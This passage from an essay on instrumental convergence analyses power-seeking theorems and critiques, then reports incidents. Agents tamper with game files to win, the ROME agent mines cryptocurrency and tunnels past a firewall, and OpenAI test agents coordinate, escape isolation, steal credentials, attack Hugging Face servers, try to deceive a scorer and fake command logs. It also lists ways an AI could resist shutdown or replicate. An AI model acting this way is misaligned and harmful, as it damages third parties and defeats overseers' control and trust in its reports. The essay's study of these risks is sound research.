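If a failed attempt does no harm and the agent plays on, its chance of winning is 0.80 × 0.93 + 0.20 × 0.90 = 0.924. The attempt is now worth making, but only slightly better than the 0.90 chance of winning without it.

A system looking for a hard mathematical proof is in a different position. Suppose it finds the proof with probability 0.10 on its own hardware and 0.60 with more hardware. If an attempt to acquire that hardware succeeds with probability 0.80, making the attempt raises the system's chance of finding the proof from 0.10 to 0.48, even if a failed attempt ends the search.

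| | Without the attempt | With the processors in hand | Attempt, if failure forfeits | Attempt, if failure costs nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess game | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.744 | 0.924 |
| Hard proof | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.50 |

The numbers are invented, but the rule behind them is general. Let p₀ be the score without the resource, p₁ the score with it, q the probability that the attempt works, and f the score the system can still expect after a failure. The attempt pays when

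q × (p₁ − p₀) > (1 − q) × (p₀ − f)

The left side is the expected gain and the right side is the expected loss. Any other loss, such as time spent on the attempt, also goes on the right. With forfeiture, the chess player has an expected gain of 0.024 and an expected loss of 0.18, while the proof-finder has an expected gain of 0.40 and an expected loss of 0.02.

### What tips the balance

Acquiring resources is worthwhile only if the system has room for improvement. If a chess player already wins 90 per cent of its games and a failed attempt to acquire more processors means forfeiting, the attempt must succeed more than 90 per cent of the time to be worth making, even if the new processors would make the player perfect. Marvin Minsky's machine for proving the Riemann hypothesis is therefore a better example for the argument than a strong chess player with one game to play.

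Failure also has to do little harm to the agent's chance of winning. In the chess case the break-even value of f is 0.78, so the attempt is worthwhile if an agent that gets caught still has a better than 78 per cent chance of winning. Operators can lower q with better security and lower f by responding firmly to a break-in.

A long horizon often helps because the system can use the resource repeatedly. Suppose the agent plays n games, keeps the processors for all of them if it gets them, and forfeits only the first game if it fails. Its expected number of wins is 0.90n without the attempt and 0.924n − 0.18 with it, so the attempt is worthwhile if it plays eight or more games. Repeated games fit Omohundro's chess robot better than a single game does, because the robot gains utility with every win. But a long horizon can also make failure worse. If the operators respond to a failed attempt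 by shutting the agent down for good, its expected number of wins with the attempt is 0.744n, which is lower than 0.90n for any number of games.

The last condition concerns what the objective counts. An episode is one bounded run of a task, such as a single game, after which the score is final. If the processors would arrive only after the current episode, an agent whose objective covers only that episode has no reason to want them. The agent would have a reason if its objective counted games won anywhere in the world, at any time, because the processors would add 0.03 of a win to every later game. The attempt works 80 per cent of the time, so it is worth an average of 0.024 of a win per later game.

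### Helpful and best

Arbital distinguishes the claim that a strategy helps from the claim that it is the best one available. Suppose the chess agent could spend the same time studying its opponent's old games, which would raise its chance of winning to 0.95. Trying for the processors at no risk would still give it a better chance than doing nothing (0.924 compared with 0.90), but the agent will study instead. Evidence that more computing power improves a system's play supports only the claim that acquiring it helps.

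We can sometimes establish the stronger claim without knowing the best plan, by finding one plan that uses outside resources and scores higher than any plan without them could. Arbital applies this argument to a machine that makes as many paperclips as it can. Turning the matter of every reachable star into paperclips yields far more than any plan that uses only the matter the machine started with. Outside resources make no such difference in a single chess game, because a player that wins nearly every time without them has almost nothing left to gain.

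### Objectives with a limit

This suggests giving systems objectives that they can finish. Arbital accepts that some agents would acquire only the minimum they need. Its example is an agent that is penalized for its impact on the world and has goals it can satisfy with limited effort in a limited region of space and time. But designers would have to build such an agent on purpose, and if they got it wrong, the agent would again have an incentive to acquire more resources.

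Capping an agent's objective does not by itself remove its reason to acquire resources. Suppose an agent's objective is to win at least one of ten games, and it wins each with probability 0.90, independently of the others. It will lose all ten about once in ten billion tries, so trying to get more processors is not worthwhile if the attempt carries any noticeable risk. But if the attempt has no downside, a strict maximiser will make it even to raise its probability of success by less than one in ten billion.

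Bostrom made a similar point about an AI that has to produce one million paperclips, as the economist Joshua Gans (2018) recounts in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*. The target doesn't limit how much effort the AI puts into making sure it has succeeded. The AI can never be completely certain, so it may keep making paperclips to be safe. If the target is exactly one million, it may instead spend resources on counting them ever more carefully.

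*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2020), by Michael Cohen, Badri Vellambi and Marcus Hutter, describes an agent that maximises only its reward for the current episode. The agent runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, who gives it tasks and enters its rewards. The episode ends when the operator leaves the room. The agent might persuade the operator to do something outside, but by then it can earn no more reward in that episode. Gaining power in the outside world therefore would not increase the reward it is maximising, however intelligent it is.

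The agent also has to learn that events outside the room do not determine its rewards. It could settle on a mistaken world model in which they do, even though that model fits all its past rewards. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter therefore make the agent favour models that need less computer memory. They assume that a model that also simulates the outside world will need more memory than an equally accurate one that does not. The agent explores by sometimes letting a human mentor choose its actions. Under these assumptions, they prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and has no incentive to seek outside power.

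The guarantee holds eventually but doesn't cover the first episodes, and the algorithm is too demanding to run. The guarantee also depends on the room, because short episodes alone would not stop the proof-finder from acquiring processors that help it within a single search. An agent with a network connection can send out a command and use the result minutes later.

Training can also undo a short horizon. In experiments by Krueger and colleagues, learners set to maximize only the present reward still gave up some of it for later rewards when population-based training selected among them. To limit an objective to one episode, designers have to make sure nothing else in training rewards what happens after it ends.

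### Whether most objectives favour more options

Applying the payoff rule requires knowing the system's objective. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, asked what an agent would do if its objective could be almost anything. They used Markov decision processes, which consist of states, actions that lead from one state to another, and a reward for each state. An optimal policy collects the highest possible total reward, with later rewards weighted by the discount rate, γ. When γ is 0, only the next state matters, and when it is close to 1, the distant future matters almost as much as the present.

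In a simple example, an agent stands at a fork. Going left leads to one outcome, A, and going right leads to a hallway with doors to three others, B, C and D. The agent stays for good in whichever outcome it reaches. Each state's reward is drawn independently from the same continuous distribution. If only the final outcome matters, the agent heads for the best of the four. Each is equally likely to be the best, so going right is optimal with probability 3/4. The best outcome is more often on the side with more outcomes, so the agent usually goes there even though it doesn't value options for their own sake.

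The same result follows from counting. There are 24 ways to assign the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the outcomes. The 4 falls on the left in 6 of them and on the right in 18. Turner and colleagues use this kind of count to define "most", taking a reward function and comparing all the ways of shuffling its rewards among the states. In outline, they prove that if the options after one action include a relabelled copy of the options after another, the first action is optimal for at least as many of the shuffled versions as the second. The theorem requires that the agent cannot reach either set of options by another route.

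The horizon matters here too. If the rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, the probability that going right is optimal works out as

1/2 + γ/4

At γ = 0 the agent only compares A with the hallway, so the two directions are equally likely. At 0.5 the figure is 62.5 per cent, and it approaches 75 per cent as γ approaches 1.

Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over possible reward functions. They leave out the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer affect, and rescale the total. With uniform rewards, A has a power of 1/2 and the hallway has 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws. In many of these models, being switched off is a state with no exit, like A, while staying on leads to several others. Optimal policies with a long horizon therefore tend to avoid being switched off. In Pac-Man, for example,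 most reward functions favour staying away from the ghosts, though few resemble the game's real score.

However, it is not true by definition that optimal policies seek power. In an appendix, Turner and colleagues describe an environment where one path leads to three possible end points and another leads to only two of them. The first path gives more power (3/4 versus 2/3), but it is a detour unless the third end point is the best one, so it is optimal in only a third of cases.

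### What the theorem leaves open about trained systems

The theorem covers optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can fully observe. Turner and colleagues point out that learned policies are rarely optimal and that agents can only partly observe most real tasks. They expect their main conclusions to carry over, but say they have not proved that superintelligent agents would seek power. They conjecture that keeping options open leads to accumulating resources at other agents' expense.

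The system also has to be able to find an option to benefit from it. Turner and colleagues imagine a room with three exits, two of which open only in response to two particular actions out of an astronomically large number. Another room has two exits that are easy to find. An optimal agent has more power in the first room, but a learner that begins by acting at random has more in the second, because it will almost certainly never find the hidden exits. For the same reason, blind search did not find plans to rob banks. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) contains a version of the theorem and extends the theory to learned policies in a later chapter.

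Designers do not choose reward functions at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good one, but think it may be hard to find one that does not encourage harmful power-seeking. Much of the later criticism concerns the gap between possible objectives and the ones that training produces.

### Thorstad's objections

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) separates three claims that often share one name. The weakest is that certain things, such as power, would help with a wide range of goals. A stronger claim is that a wide range of agents would pursue them. The strongest is that these agents would pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other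 people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law.

In the chess example, trying to break into a server gains the agent only 0.024 of a win, even if failure has no consequences. An objective that subtracted 0.03 of a win for breaking in would stop it. The proof-finder gains 0.38 even when failure means forfeiture, so the penalty needed to stop it would be more than twelve times as large. A mild aversion to taking other people's property therefore protects that property only when the system has little to gain from taking it.

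Thorstad first objects that the theorem supports a different premise from the one at issue. A tendency to avoid shutdown would explain why people might be unable to stop an agent that was already trying to disempower them, but it does not show that the agent would try. Power in the theorem's sense means only being in a good position to achieve one's goals, and an agent could want that for a goal such as saving whales.

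His second objection replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. In each, it does something like counting sheep. Suppose nine such states replace A in the fork example. Nine of the twelve outcomes are then on the left, so going left is optimal with probability 3/4. If real agents would behave like this, designers could make them safe by offering them Dreamland. If they would instead recognise that nine ways of counting sheep are worth about the same, then counting states does not predict their choice in either this example or the original one.

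This objection is a serious problem for the counting argument, because the figure of 3/4 depends on giving each state its own independent reward. A chess agent values servers only for the games they help it win, so a hundred different servers that lead to the same extra wins do not give it a hundred independent chances of something better. But the objection does not affect the proof-finder, which has reason to acquire processors because its objective is known and the gain is large.

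Thorstad's third objection is that an agent maximises the values it has, not a shuffled version of them. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping those numbers on paper doesn't show that he might easily have had the swapped values. Adding blackmail and murder to the list increases the number of shuffled versions that favour crime, but it doesn't make him more likely to commit a crime. There is a similar concession on Arbital that if you treasure a particular oak tree, it is irrelevant that cutting it down for wood would serve most other goals.

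How reassuring this is depends on training. Thorstad accepts that training can leave a system with flawed goals, and gives examples from simple systems, such as an agent that learned to collect keys instead of using them to open chests. He expects more capable systems with broader training to fail less badly. He asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up its research if its only aim were to cure cancer quickly, and it answered no. That answer is evidence that the model can recognise a monstrous plan when somebody describes it, but much weaker evidence that an agent would reject a less obvious shortcut it came across in the middle of a task.

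### Gallow and Tarsney on random goals

Gallow also starts from randomly chosen desires. Among other biases, he finds one toward choices that leave more options open later, which favours a risky grab for resources, and one toward choices that leave less to chance, which counts against it. When asked about a particular decision in an online discussion, Gallow replied that he had no idea which bias would be stronger. Thorstad reports that Gallow also argues that disempowering people might close off options, because an agent would have fewer others to interact with.

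Some critics answer that one should compare classes of plans rather than single plans. If nine out of ten plans begin with buying a better machine and each is equally likely to be the best, there is a 90% chance that the best plan begins that way. This is the same reasoning as in the fork example, and it needs the same assumption about how likely each plan is to be best. Gallow says he chose the most natural probability distribution over desires, and asks anyone who objects to say which one to use instead. That is a fair challenge to anyone who claims that "most" goals favour acquiring resources. For a particular trained system, the distribution would have to come from its training.

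In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends part of the claim. He notes that the earlier theorems rely on quite specific assumptions, such as that an agent maximises a discounted sum of rewards over time. His agents face decision trees that branch at choices and chance events, and they may rank the final outcomes in any order. He still assumes that they maximise expected utility, which he calls a substantive assumption. To represent ignorance of an agent's goals, he draws its utility function at random, without favouring any outcome over another.

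In this setting, Tarsney finds that power is a convergent instrumental goal, but that it is often impossible to tell which of an agent's options offers more power without knowing something about its final goals. A variation on the fork shows the difficulty. On the left, the agent can choose between two outcomes. On the right, it has an 80 per cent chance of being able to choose among three others, and otherwise gets nothing. If the outcomes' utilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, going right is better in only 38 per cent of cases. If each outcome is worth at least twice the next best, going right is better whenever the best of the five is on the right, which is 60 per cent of the time. So whether going right is better in most cases depends on what kind of goals the agent is likely to have.

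The difficulty shrinks as one option comes closer to giving the agent total control. If going right guaranteed the agent its pick of all five outcomes, it could never do worse by going right, whatever its goals. Tarsney therefore concludes that the claim is more predictive for agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. It is less predictive for an agent deciding whether to break into one server, because that choice depends on the particular payoffs.

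### An AI with a control problem of its own

In Gans's model, people are ranked by power from 0 to 1, and an AI can use resources to raise its own power. Once it reaches a given level, it can take everything from everyone below that level. It keeps raising its power as long as the next increase brings in more resources than it uses.

Suppose everyone holds the same amount of resources and the total is 1. If raising its holdings to y uses up 0.4y², the AI gains more than it uses at every step, so it takes everything and has 0.6 left. If raising its holdings to y uses up y² instead, the AI stops at half the total, where the next step would use up as much as it brings in, and has 0.25 left. So even an AI for which more resources are always better may stop before taking everything.

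Gans assumes that an AI can improve itself only by switching on other AIs with specialised goals, and that gaining power takes an AI that specialises in gaining power. A paperclip maker that switched one on would face the same problem that people face with the paperclip maker. The new AI would be stronger, have a different goal, and take the paperclip maker's resources. The paperclip maker would end up with no paperclips, so it leaves the specialist off. It may still switch on research AIs, since they cannot seize anything from it.

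Gans argues that even if the paperclip maker gave the specialist the goal of handing over what it takes, the specialist might keep accumulating power because it could never be sure that its work was finished. He acknowledges that the argument fails for an AI that can improve itself while remaining committed to its original goal, and he does not claim to know whether such an AI is possible.

Gans's argument for restraint applies to an AI that must create something stronger than itself. Acquiring most outside resources, such as a login or a borrowed server, does not require that. In the chess example, an agent that wants more processors can run the same program on a second machine without creating a new agent with its own goal, so the argument has little force there.

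### Models too simple to test the claim

All these results come from models that leave out most of the world. In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) ask what a model would have to include to test the most extreme version of the argument, which is that virtually any goal would lead to human extinction if an AI pursued it far enough. They take no position on whether this is true.

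They compare the problem to a dispute over whether a rocket will reach the Moon. If somebody argues that it will miss because the Moon moves, then a model with a stationary Moon cannot settle the matter, however precise it is. Similarly, they go through a standard argument for extinction and list what a model needs to represent each step:

- Human concepts such as happiness and harm must arise from the details of the environment. A model with one action labelled "help" and another labelled "harm" is no use.
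- The agent must be able to take apart or change almost anything in the environment.
- Some outcomes must represent human extinction.
- The environment must offer at least one way around restrictions on the agent. It might contain other agents that respond to it, for example, or let it copy itself.

The model must also be a serious attempt to represent reality. For a rigorous proof, it has to be simple enough for experts to find nearly optimal strategies and prove that they are nearly optimal. Kovarik and colleagues observe that each of the other conditions seems to make a model considerably more complex. Any model that is informative about extinction may therefore be impossible to solve.

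By these standards, the fork with four outcomes is not a test, because its outcomes are only labels with rewards attached and it contains nothing the agent could take apart. The chess calculation is not a test either, since it assumes the probability that a break-in works instead of deriving it from a model of servers and guards. Both can show whether a conclusion follows from its assumptions, but neither can show that the assumptions hold for a real system.

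Kovarik and colleagues also note that nobody should test the extinction claim by experiment unless they are already confident that it is false. But researchers can test the more modest claim about resources by giving an agent a game it is likely to lose, leaving it a way to get outside help, and seeing whether the agent uses it.

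## What general-purpose agents have done with narrow tasks

In 2025, the non-profit Palisade Research told several language models to beat a strong chess engine, and some of them tampered with the game's files instead of outplaying the engine. This is the closest test so far of Omohundro's chess robot thought experiment. A language model with access to a computer terminal is a general system, and winning at chess is a very narrow objective.

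*Winning at All Cost* (2025) describes a smaller test with noughts and crosses. The opponent played perfectly, so an agent could win only by breaking the rules. The game ran from files that the agent could edit. One stored the position and whose turn it was, another contained the rules, and a third ran the opponent.

Agents that cheated mostly rewrote the stored position, putting themselves one move from winning, giving themselves an extra turn or removing the opponent's pieces. Less often they rewrote the rules, and some, especially OpenAI's o3-mini, tried to replace the opponent with a weaker program. With a prompt labelled "no_lose", models frequently left the game rather than make a move that might lead to defeat.

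Müller and Cannon asked how a chess computer could act outside the frame of its game. These agents did so easily, because a language model can work with files as well as chess positions. However, they gained only control over a few files, which is a kind of access but brings no money or extra computing power.

The unbeatable opponent also makes cheating unusually attractive. Under the payoff rule, trying to get a resource is worthwhile when the expected gain exceeds the expected loss. If only a win counts, an agent that cannot win honestly has nothing to lose by cheating, so any chance of success makes the attempt worthwhile. The test is therefore weak evidence of how an agent that usually wins would behave.

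### Cryptocurrency mining during training

ROME is a language-model agent that writes software and operates a computer terminal. Its developers, a team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba, describe it in *Let It Flow* (2025). It was not exceptionally capable, solving 57 per cent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test that uses real software faults. In training, it earned reward for completing tasks such as repairing code.

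Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers. The developers first suspected a network misconfiguration or an intruder, but the violations recurred across several runs. They compared the firewall's timestamps with their training records and found that the traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was running code, and the logs showed that the agent had started the actions itself.

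ROME used some of the processors assigned to it to mine cryptocurrency (doing calculations that earn digital coins). It also connected from a server to an outside machine in a way that can let an outsider get past a firewall. According to *Let It Flow*, neither action was requested in any prompt or needed for the tasks.

Although a system with a narrow task sought money, this does not confirm Omohundro's prediction. Coins do not help a program repair code, so getting them was not an instrumental goal for that task. By the payoff rule, the gain is zero and any downside makes the attempt a mistake. The mining also took computing power away from training. *Let It Flow* calls the events "instrumental side effects", which is an odd phrase because a side effect does not have to serve any goal.

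A defender of the argument could suppose that ROME had acquired a goal beyond its current task for which money would be useful. ROME would then probably have tried to keep or spend the coins, but the developers report no such attempt.

A simpler possibility is that training failed to discourage the behaviour. An agent that mines coins and also repairs the code can still earn the reward, so reinforcement learning may strengthen the mining along with the repair.

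This would make the incident weaker evidence for instrumental convergence but no less worrying, because the agent still left its sandbox and its behaviour would be harder to predict. Nobody could have foreseen the mining by asking what would help the agent repair code.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They had a narrow assignment. The test, ExploitGym, consists of 898 hacking tasks. In each, an agent has to break into a program using one specified flaw and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in.

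OpenAI says in its technical report that it switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking to measure the most its models could do. The agents also ran without the standing instructions and automatic review that OpenAI uses in its products. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from the Internet and from one another, but they could all install software from a shared internal store.

In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed the agents' behaviour from about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They estimate that 95 per cent of the agents were copies of an internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work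 with other agents. Nearly all the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

The main message board began on 8 July, when an agent with an impossible task found that it could leave messages in the software store and asked for help. About 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI had launched eventually used the board. Working together, they reached the Internet, took control of a cloud computer that somebody else had rented, and found Hugging Face login credentials that users had left exposed.

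About 700 of the agents took part in the attack that followed. By OpenAI's account, agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, gained administrator-level access to a cluster of machines and downloaded four private code repositories. They had obtained computing power, data, access and one another's help, all beyond what OpenAI had given them.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the agents' actions as misaligned with the goals of the assigned tasks, which existed to measure hacking skill. The agents were trying to get a passing score, but they didn't need the attack even for that. Within hours of starting the board, they had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task without breaking into its program. Wijk and colleagues conclude that submitting the calculated flag would have been enough.

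The agents did not rely on it, because they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and inferred that a scorer would check their transcripts and reject a flag obtained the wrong way. OpenAI was not running that check, but the agents spent days trying to deceive the scorer they imagined. By 13 July they had not found a general way to do it. Many of their runs, including those of the attack's main coordinators, had ended abruptly on 12 July.

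They were therefore seeking outside resources to achieve a goal, but they misunderstood what it required. Omohundro and Bostrom usually picture an agent that plans well. An agent with a false belief about its task can have an equally strong motive to acquire resources, and its operators may not foresee this because they know the resources won't help with the task.

### What the agents were looking for

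In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had been searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers to the test. OpenAI's technical report also says that they tried to cheat by finding solutions online. According to Wijk and colleagues, however, many agents were already confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution, so they were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked and then trick it.

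To examine this, the investigators took 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour of recruitment and had an AI model label the reasons for joining that they gave in their written reasoning. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
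| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When the model had to choose one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60 per cent of the agents and solutions or records for about 30 per cent. These figures are rough because the investigators had no time to inspect the labels carefully, and because the model that did their analysis was GPT-5.6 Sol, copies of which had joined the attack.

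On either account, the agents wanted access because it might improve their scores. The 66 agents interested in infrastructure or credentials come closest to Omohundro's prediction, because these are useful for many purposes. But Wijk and colleagues also found that agents often didn't clearly know how the attack would help and just hoped to find something interesting.

The agents often recognised that the attack was outside their assignment. "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra", one of them wrote. One agent refused to take part because the activity was malicious, and another vetoed a proposal to email the owner of a private dataset, which it regarded as social engineering. But of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 per cent joined in. The investigators found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human,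 and none did.

GPT-4o rejected a monstrous plan for curing cancer when Thorstad described it. The agents at OpenAI could also recognise that a plan was wrong, but most of them carried it out anyway. An agent's ability to recognise other people's interests is not enough to protect those people if it has little influence on what the agent does.

Some behaviour is hard to explain by self-interest. Agents volunteered for experiments that could end their own runs, so that others could learn from the result. The payoff rule partly explains this, because some volunteers thought they had already spoiled their chances by seeing the calculated flag and had little to lose. But it does not explain why agents shared discoveries that did not help with their own tasks, or why some handed their notes to others as their runs were ending.

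### Four explanations

Instrumental reasoning explains which agents went looking for help. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22 per cent), but these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. A never-solved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved. This roughly fits the payoff rule, since an agent with a solvable task has less to gain from outside help. Instrumental reasoning explains ROME's mining much less well, because the mining had no apparent use.

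Of the possible explanations, learned shortcuts have the most direct evidence from training. In its training records, OpenAI found an agent that had to recreate a software library it could test but not read. The agent found a way to read the library, copied it and earned the reward. Another agent had to make a post on a practice social network show a particular time, though the site had no setting for this. It gained full control of the machine and changed the time. OpenAI found that such out-of-bounds probing became more common during one of the training runs behind the research model.

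The message board had a similar history. In May, agents that needed unavailable files had begun leaving notes for one another in the software store. OpenAI thinks this behavior came from training in which agents used an official tool to collaborate, and that later rewards reinforced it. That could also explain why agents helped others to their own disadvantage.

Like the evolved radio, an agent could pick up such habits without understanding why they work. But habit probably doesn't explain the whole attack, which depended on flaws in Hugging Face's systems that the agents discovered along the way. Training may have taught them to look for workarounds when a task stalled, and they could then have planned the specific steps. If so, learned shortcuts and instrumental reasoning both contributed to the attack.

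Another possible explanation is imitation. Language models learn from text by and about people, including descriptions of break-ins, mining software and stories about machines that band together. An agent might follow a familiar pattern whether or not it helps with the task. Imitation fits ROME's mining better than instrumental reasoning does. It might also explain why the agents at OpenAI so quickly organised themselves like an engineering department, with owners, deadlines and vetoes. Berglund and colleagues showed that a model can act on a description it has only read, which makes imitation plausible, but their experiment does not link either incident to particular texts.

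Faulty test set-ups contributed. OpenAI calls the incident an outlier that combined impossible tasks, persistent agents and messages that drew other agents away from their goals. It found that agents with more room to reason were more likely to join the message board. In later preliminary experiments, agents were less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym when they ran with the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in its products, with reductions reaching a factor of 100 or more.

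This result does not settle the dispute. Critics can take it as evidence that the behaviour came from an artificial test and disappears under normal conditions. But people also give agents impossible tasks outside laboratories, and a faulty set-up explains why the agents had a motive and an opportunity, but not why they used the opportunity. Omohundro also defined a drive as a tendency that a system acts on unless something counteracts it, which an instruction to stay within bounds is meant to do.

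### Evidence that could separate them

Experimenters could start by correcting the agents' mistake about the scorer, repeating the test but telling them, truthfully, that nobody will check how they obtained the flag. Agents that reason instrumentally should then submit the calculated flag and stop. If the agents still break into other systems, habit or imitation becomes a better explanation than instrumental reasoning.

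A related experiment would offer an agent a resource that cannot help with its task, such as spare processors when speed does not matter. An agent that seeks resources only to complete its task should leave the processors alone if it understands the task. ROME's behaviour suggests that some agents would take them anyway.

Comparing versions of one model from different stages of training would test whether its shortcuts come from reinforcement learning or from imitation. If they come from reinforcement learning, they should be rare before it and increase as training rewards them, which is the pattern OpenAI reports for infrastructure probing. If they come from imitation, they should appear earlier, and removing accounts of hacking or mining from the training text should reduce them. Removing those accounts might also leave the agent without the knowledge it needs to take the shortcuts, so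 experimenters would have to check that it still knew how.

Both explanations predict fewer break-ins if the impossible tasks are removed. An agent that reasons instrumentally would need less help, and an agent that had learned to probe whenever it got stuck would get stuck less often. Removing those tasks would therefore be a useful fix, but it would do little to show which explanation is right.

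The agents' written reasoning is helpful but not conclusive evidence. Agents at OpenAI tried to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts contain a faked command or result. Wijk and colleagues found only small, obvious tests of this kind, and none of the agents seemed interested in altering their written reasoning. But the investigators relied on AI models to read the transcripts, which were often millions of words or word fragments long, and those models made mistakes and sometimes adopted the agents' point of view.

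Outsiders cannot easily run the better experiments. OpenAI had deactivated the research model and restricted access to it, so the investigators could not question it. Its training was also outside the scope of their work. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants future investigations to trace such behaviour to particular training runs and check whether a developer's remedies address the cause.

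### How often this happens

The published cases do not give a reliable rate of such incidents. *Let It Flow* gives no count of mining episodes, and the developers noticed them only because a firewall raised an alarm. Wijk and colleagues mention reports of similar improvised message boards among other companies' agents, but companies decide which incidents to publish, and disclosures omit any that nobody noticed.

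Even a company with access to all the records can miss their significance. An internal team at OpenAI observed message-board activity in May. On 27 June, another alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were communicating through the software store, and the staff on call advised that the run did not need to stop. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

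OpenAI also set limits on the outside investigation. It chose the period, from 26 June to 13 July, and could remove non-public information from the published report. The investigation did not cover the training incidents in May, the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, or whether the attack was part of a wider pattern. The investigators say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. They stand by their findings, but acknowledge that not wanting to discourage companies from inviting outsiders influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions. A commenter on the online version, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms and called for the access and editorial independence that official accident investigators have.

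The attack permits only a crude estimate. If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000 agents, the 1,200 on the message board were at most 6 per cent of those launched, and the 700 attackers at most 3.5 per cent. But these agents were mostly copies of one model, running with safeguards switched off on a test with many impossible tasks. The 700 also did not decide independently, since they read the same messages, used the same stolen credentials and recruited one another. One agent's discovery could therefore change what hundreds of others did.

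## Whether acquiring resources is the key step toward danger

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 took over a cloud computer and used other people's credentials. Writers on AI risk tend to treat this kind of behaviour as especially serious, even when the immediate damage is small, mainly because of what a system could do next with everything it has collected.

### Why threat models single it out

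Most failures of technology have a natural limit. Carlsmith gives the examples of a plane crash and a nuclear meltdown, which are terrible but passive. Contamination from a meltdown spreads and is hard to clean up, but it does not try to spread or to avoid the people cleaning it up. A system seeking power would try to do both, possibly with more skill than the people trying to contain it. For this reason, he considers his faulty grid controller, which can leave a town without power in a storm but does not threaten humanity's future, much less dangerous than one that resists attempts to take it off the grid.

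An agent can also use resources to get more resources. With money, it can rent processors and run more copies of itself, which can earn more money. Suppose an agent starts by doing paid work on one rented server, and each server earns enough in a month to rent 1.3 servers for the next. After a year the agent has 1.3¹², or about 23 servers. If a server earned only nine-tenths of its rent, the agent would have to give it up after the first month.

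Now suppose there is also a 20 per cent chance each month that somebody discovers the agent and shuts everything down. The agent then has about a 7 per cent chance (0.8¹²) of ending the year with 23 servers and a 93 per cent chance of ending it with nothing. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why people who study worst cases worry about acquisition even if most attempts would fail. The agent's growth depends on earning more than the rent and staying hidden.

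Acquiring resources can bring a system into conflict with people because somebody usually owns the resource already or wants it too. Carlsmith describes an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of AI players at hide-and-seek in a simulated world with movable blocks and ramps. It rewarded the hiders only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for spotting them. The hiders learned to block the entrances to their room, and the seekers learned to climb in with a ramp. The hiders had no use for the ramp themselves, but they then learned to fetch it first and lock it inside with them so that the seekers couldn't use it.

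The experiment is weak evidence about more dangerous settings, since nobody was trying to discourage the players from grabbing objects, and Carlsmith is unsure how much planning the players did. But it shows that a system can have a reason to take things that are useful only to its rivals. If people are trying to stop a system, it could have the same reason to take their computers and money.

A system with its own resources also depends less on its operator. An agent that runs only on its operator's server stops when the operator ends the process, but a copy on a machine the agent rented under another name, with money it earned, keeps running.

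The last reason is practical. Acquisition often leaves traces, such as network traffic, a new account or an unexpected bill, and researchers can set up a test in which an agent has to buy processors. It is much harder to test whether an agent would take over the world if it could.

### How much of power-seeking is acquisition?

Carlsmith lists 17 kinds of behaviour that would count as seeking power if a system's designers did not intend them. He does not group them, but the table sorts them by their relation to outside resources.

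| Relation to outside resources | Behaviour on Carlsmith's list |
|---|---|
| Obtains them directly | Breaking out of a contained environment; hacking; getting money or computing power; gaining unauthorised capabilities, information or channels of influence; getting people to do things for it; taking control of physical infrastructure such as factories |
| Usually requires them | Making backup copies of itself; creating or training new AI systems; coordinating illicitly with other AI systems; causing certain technologies and infrastructure to be developed |
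| Mainly protects the system or weakens people | Misleading people about its goals; resisting monitoring, retraining or shutdown; impersonating people; making people more reliant on it; manipulating public debate and politics; weakening institutions; directly harming or overpowering people |

Six of the 17 items on the list are plainly forms of acquisition, and four more usually depend on it. The sorting is rough because, for example, a system might impersonate somebody to open a bank account. Even so, acquisition accounts for a large part of the list.

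The other seven matter because Carlsmith worries about systems that gain power *or keep it*. Someone who watched only for resource acquisition would miss an agent that disables its own off switch. The agent has the same server, data and money as before, but its operators have lost their simplest means of control.

### Testing whether agents can replicate

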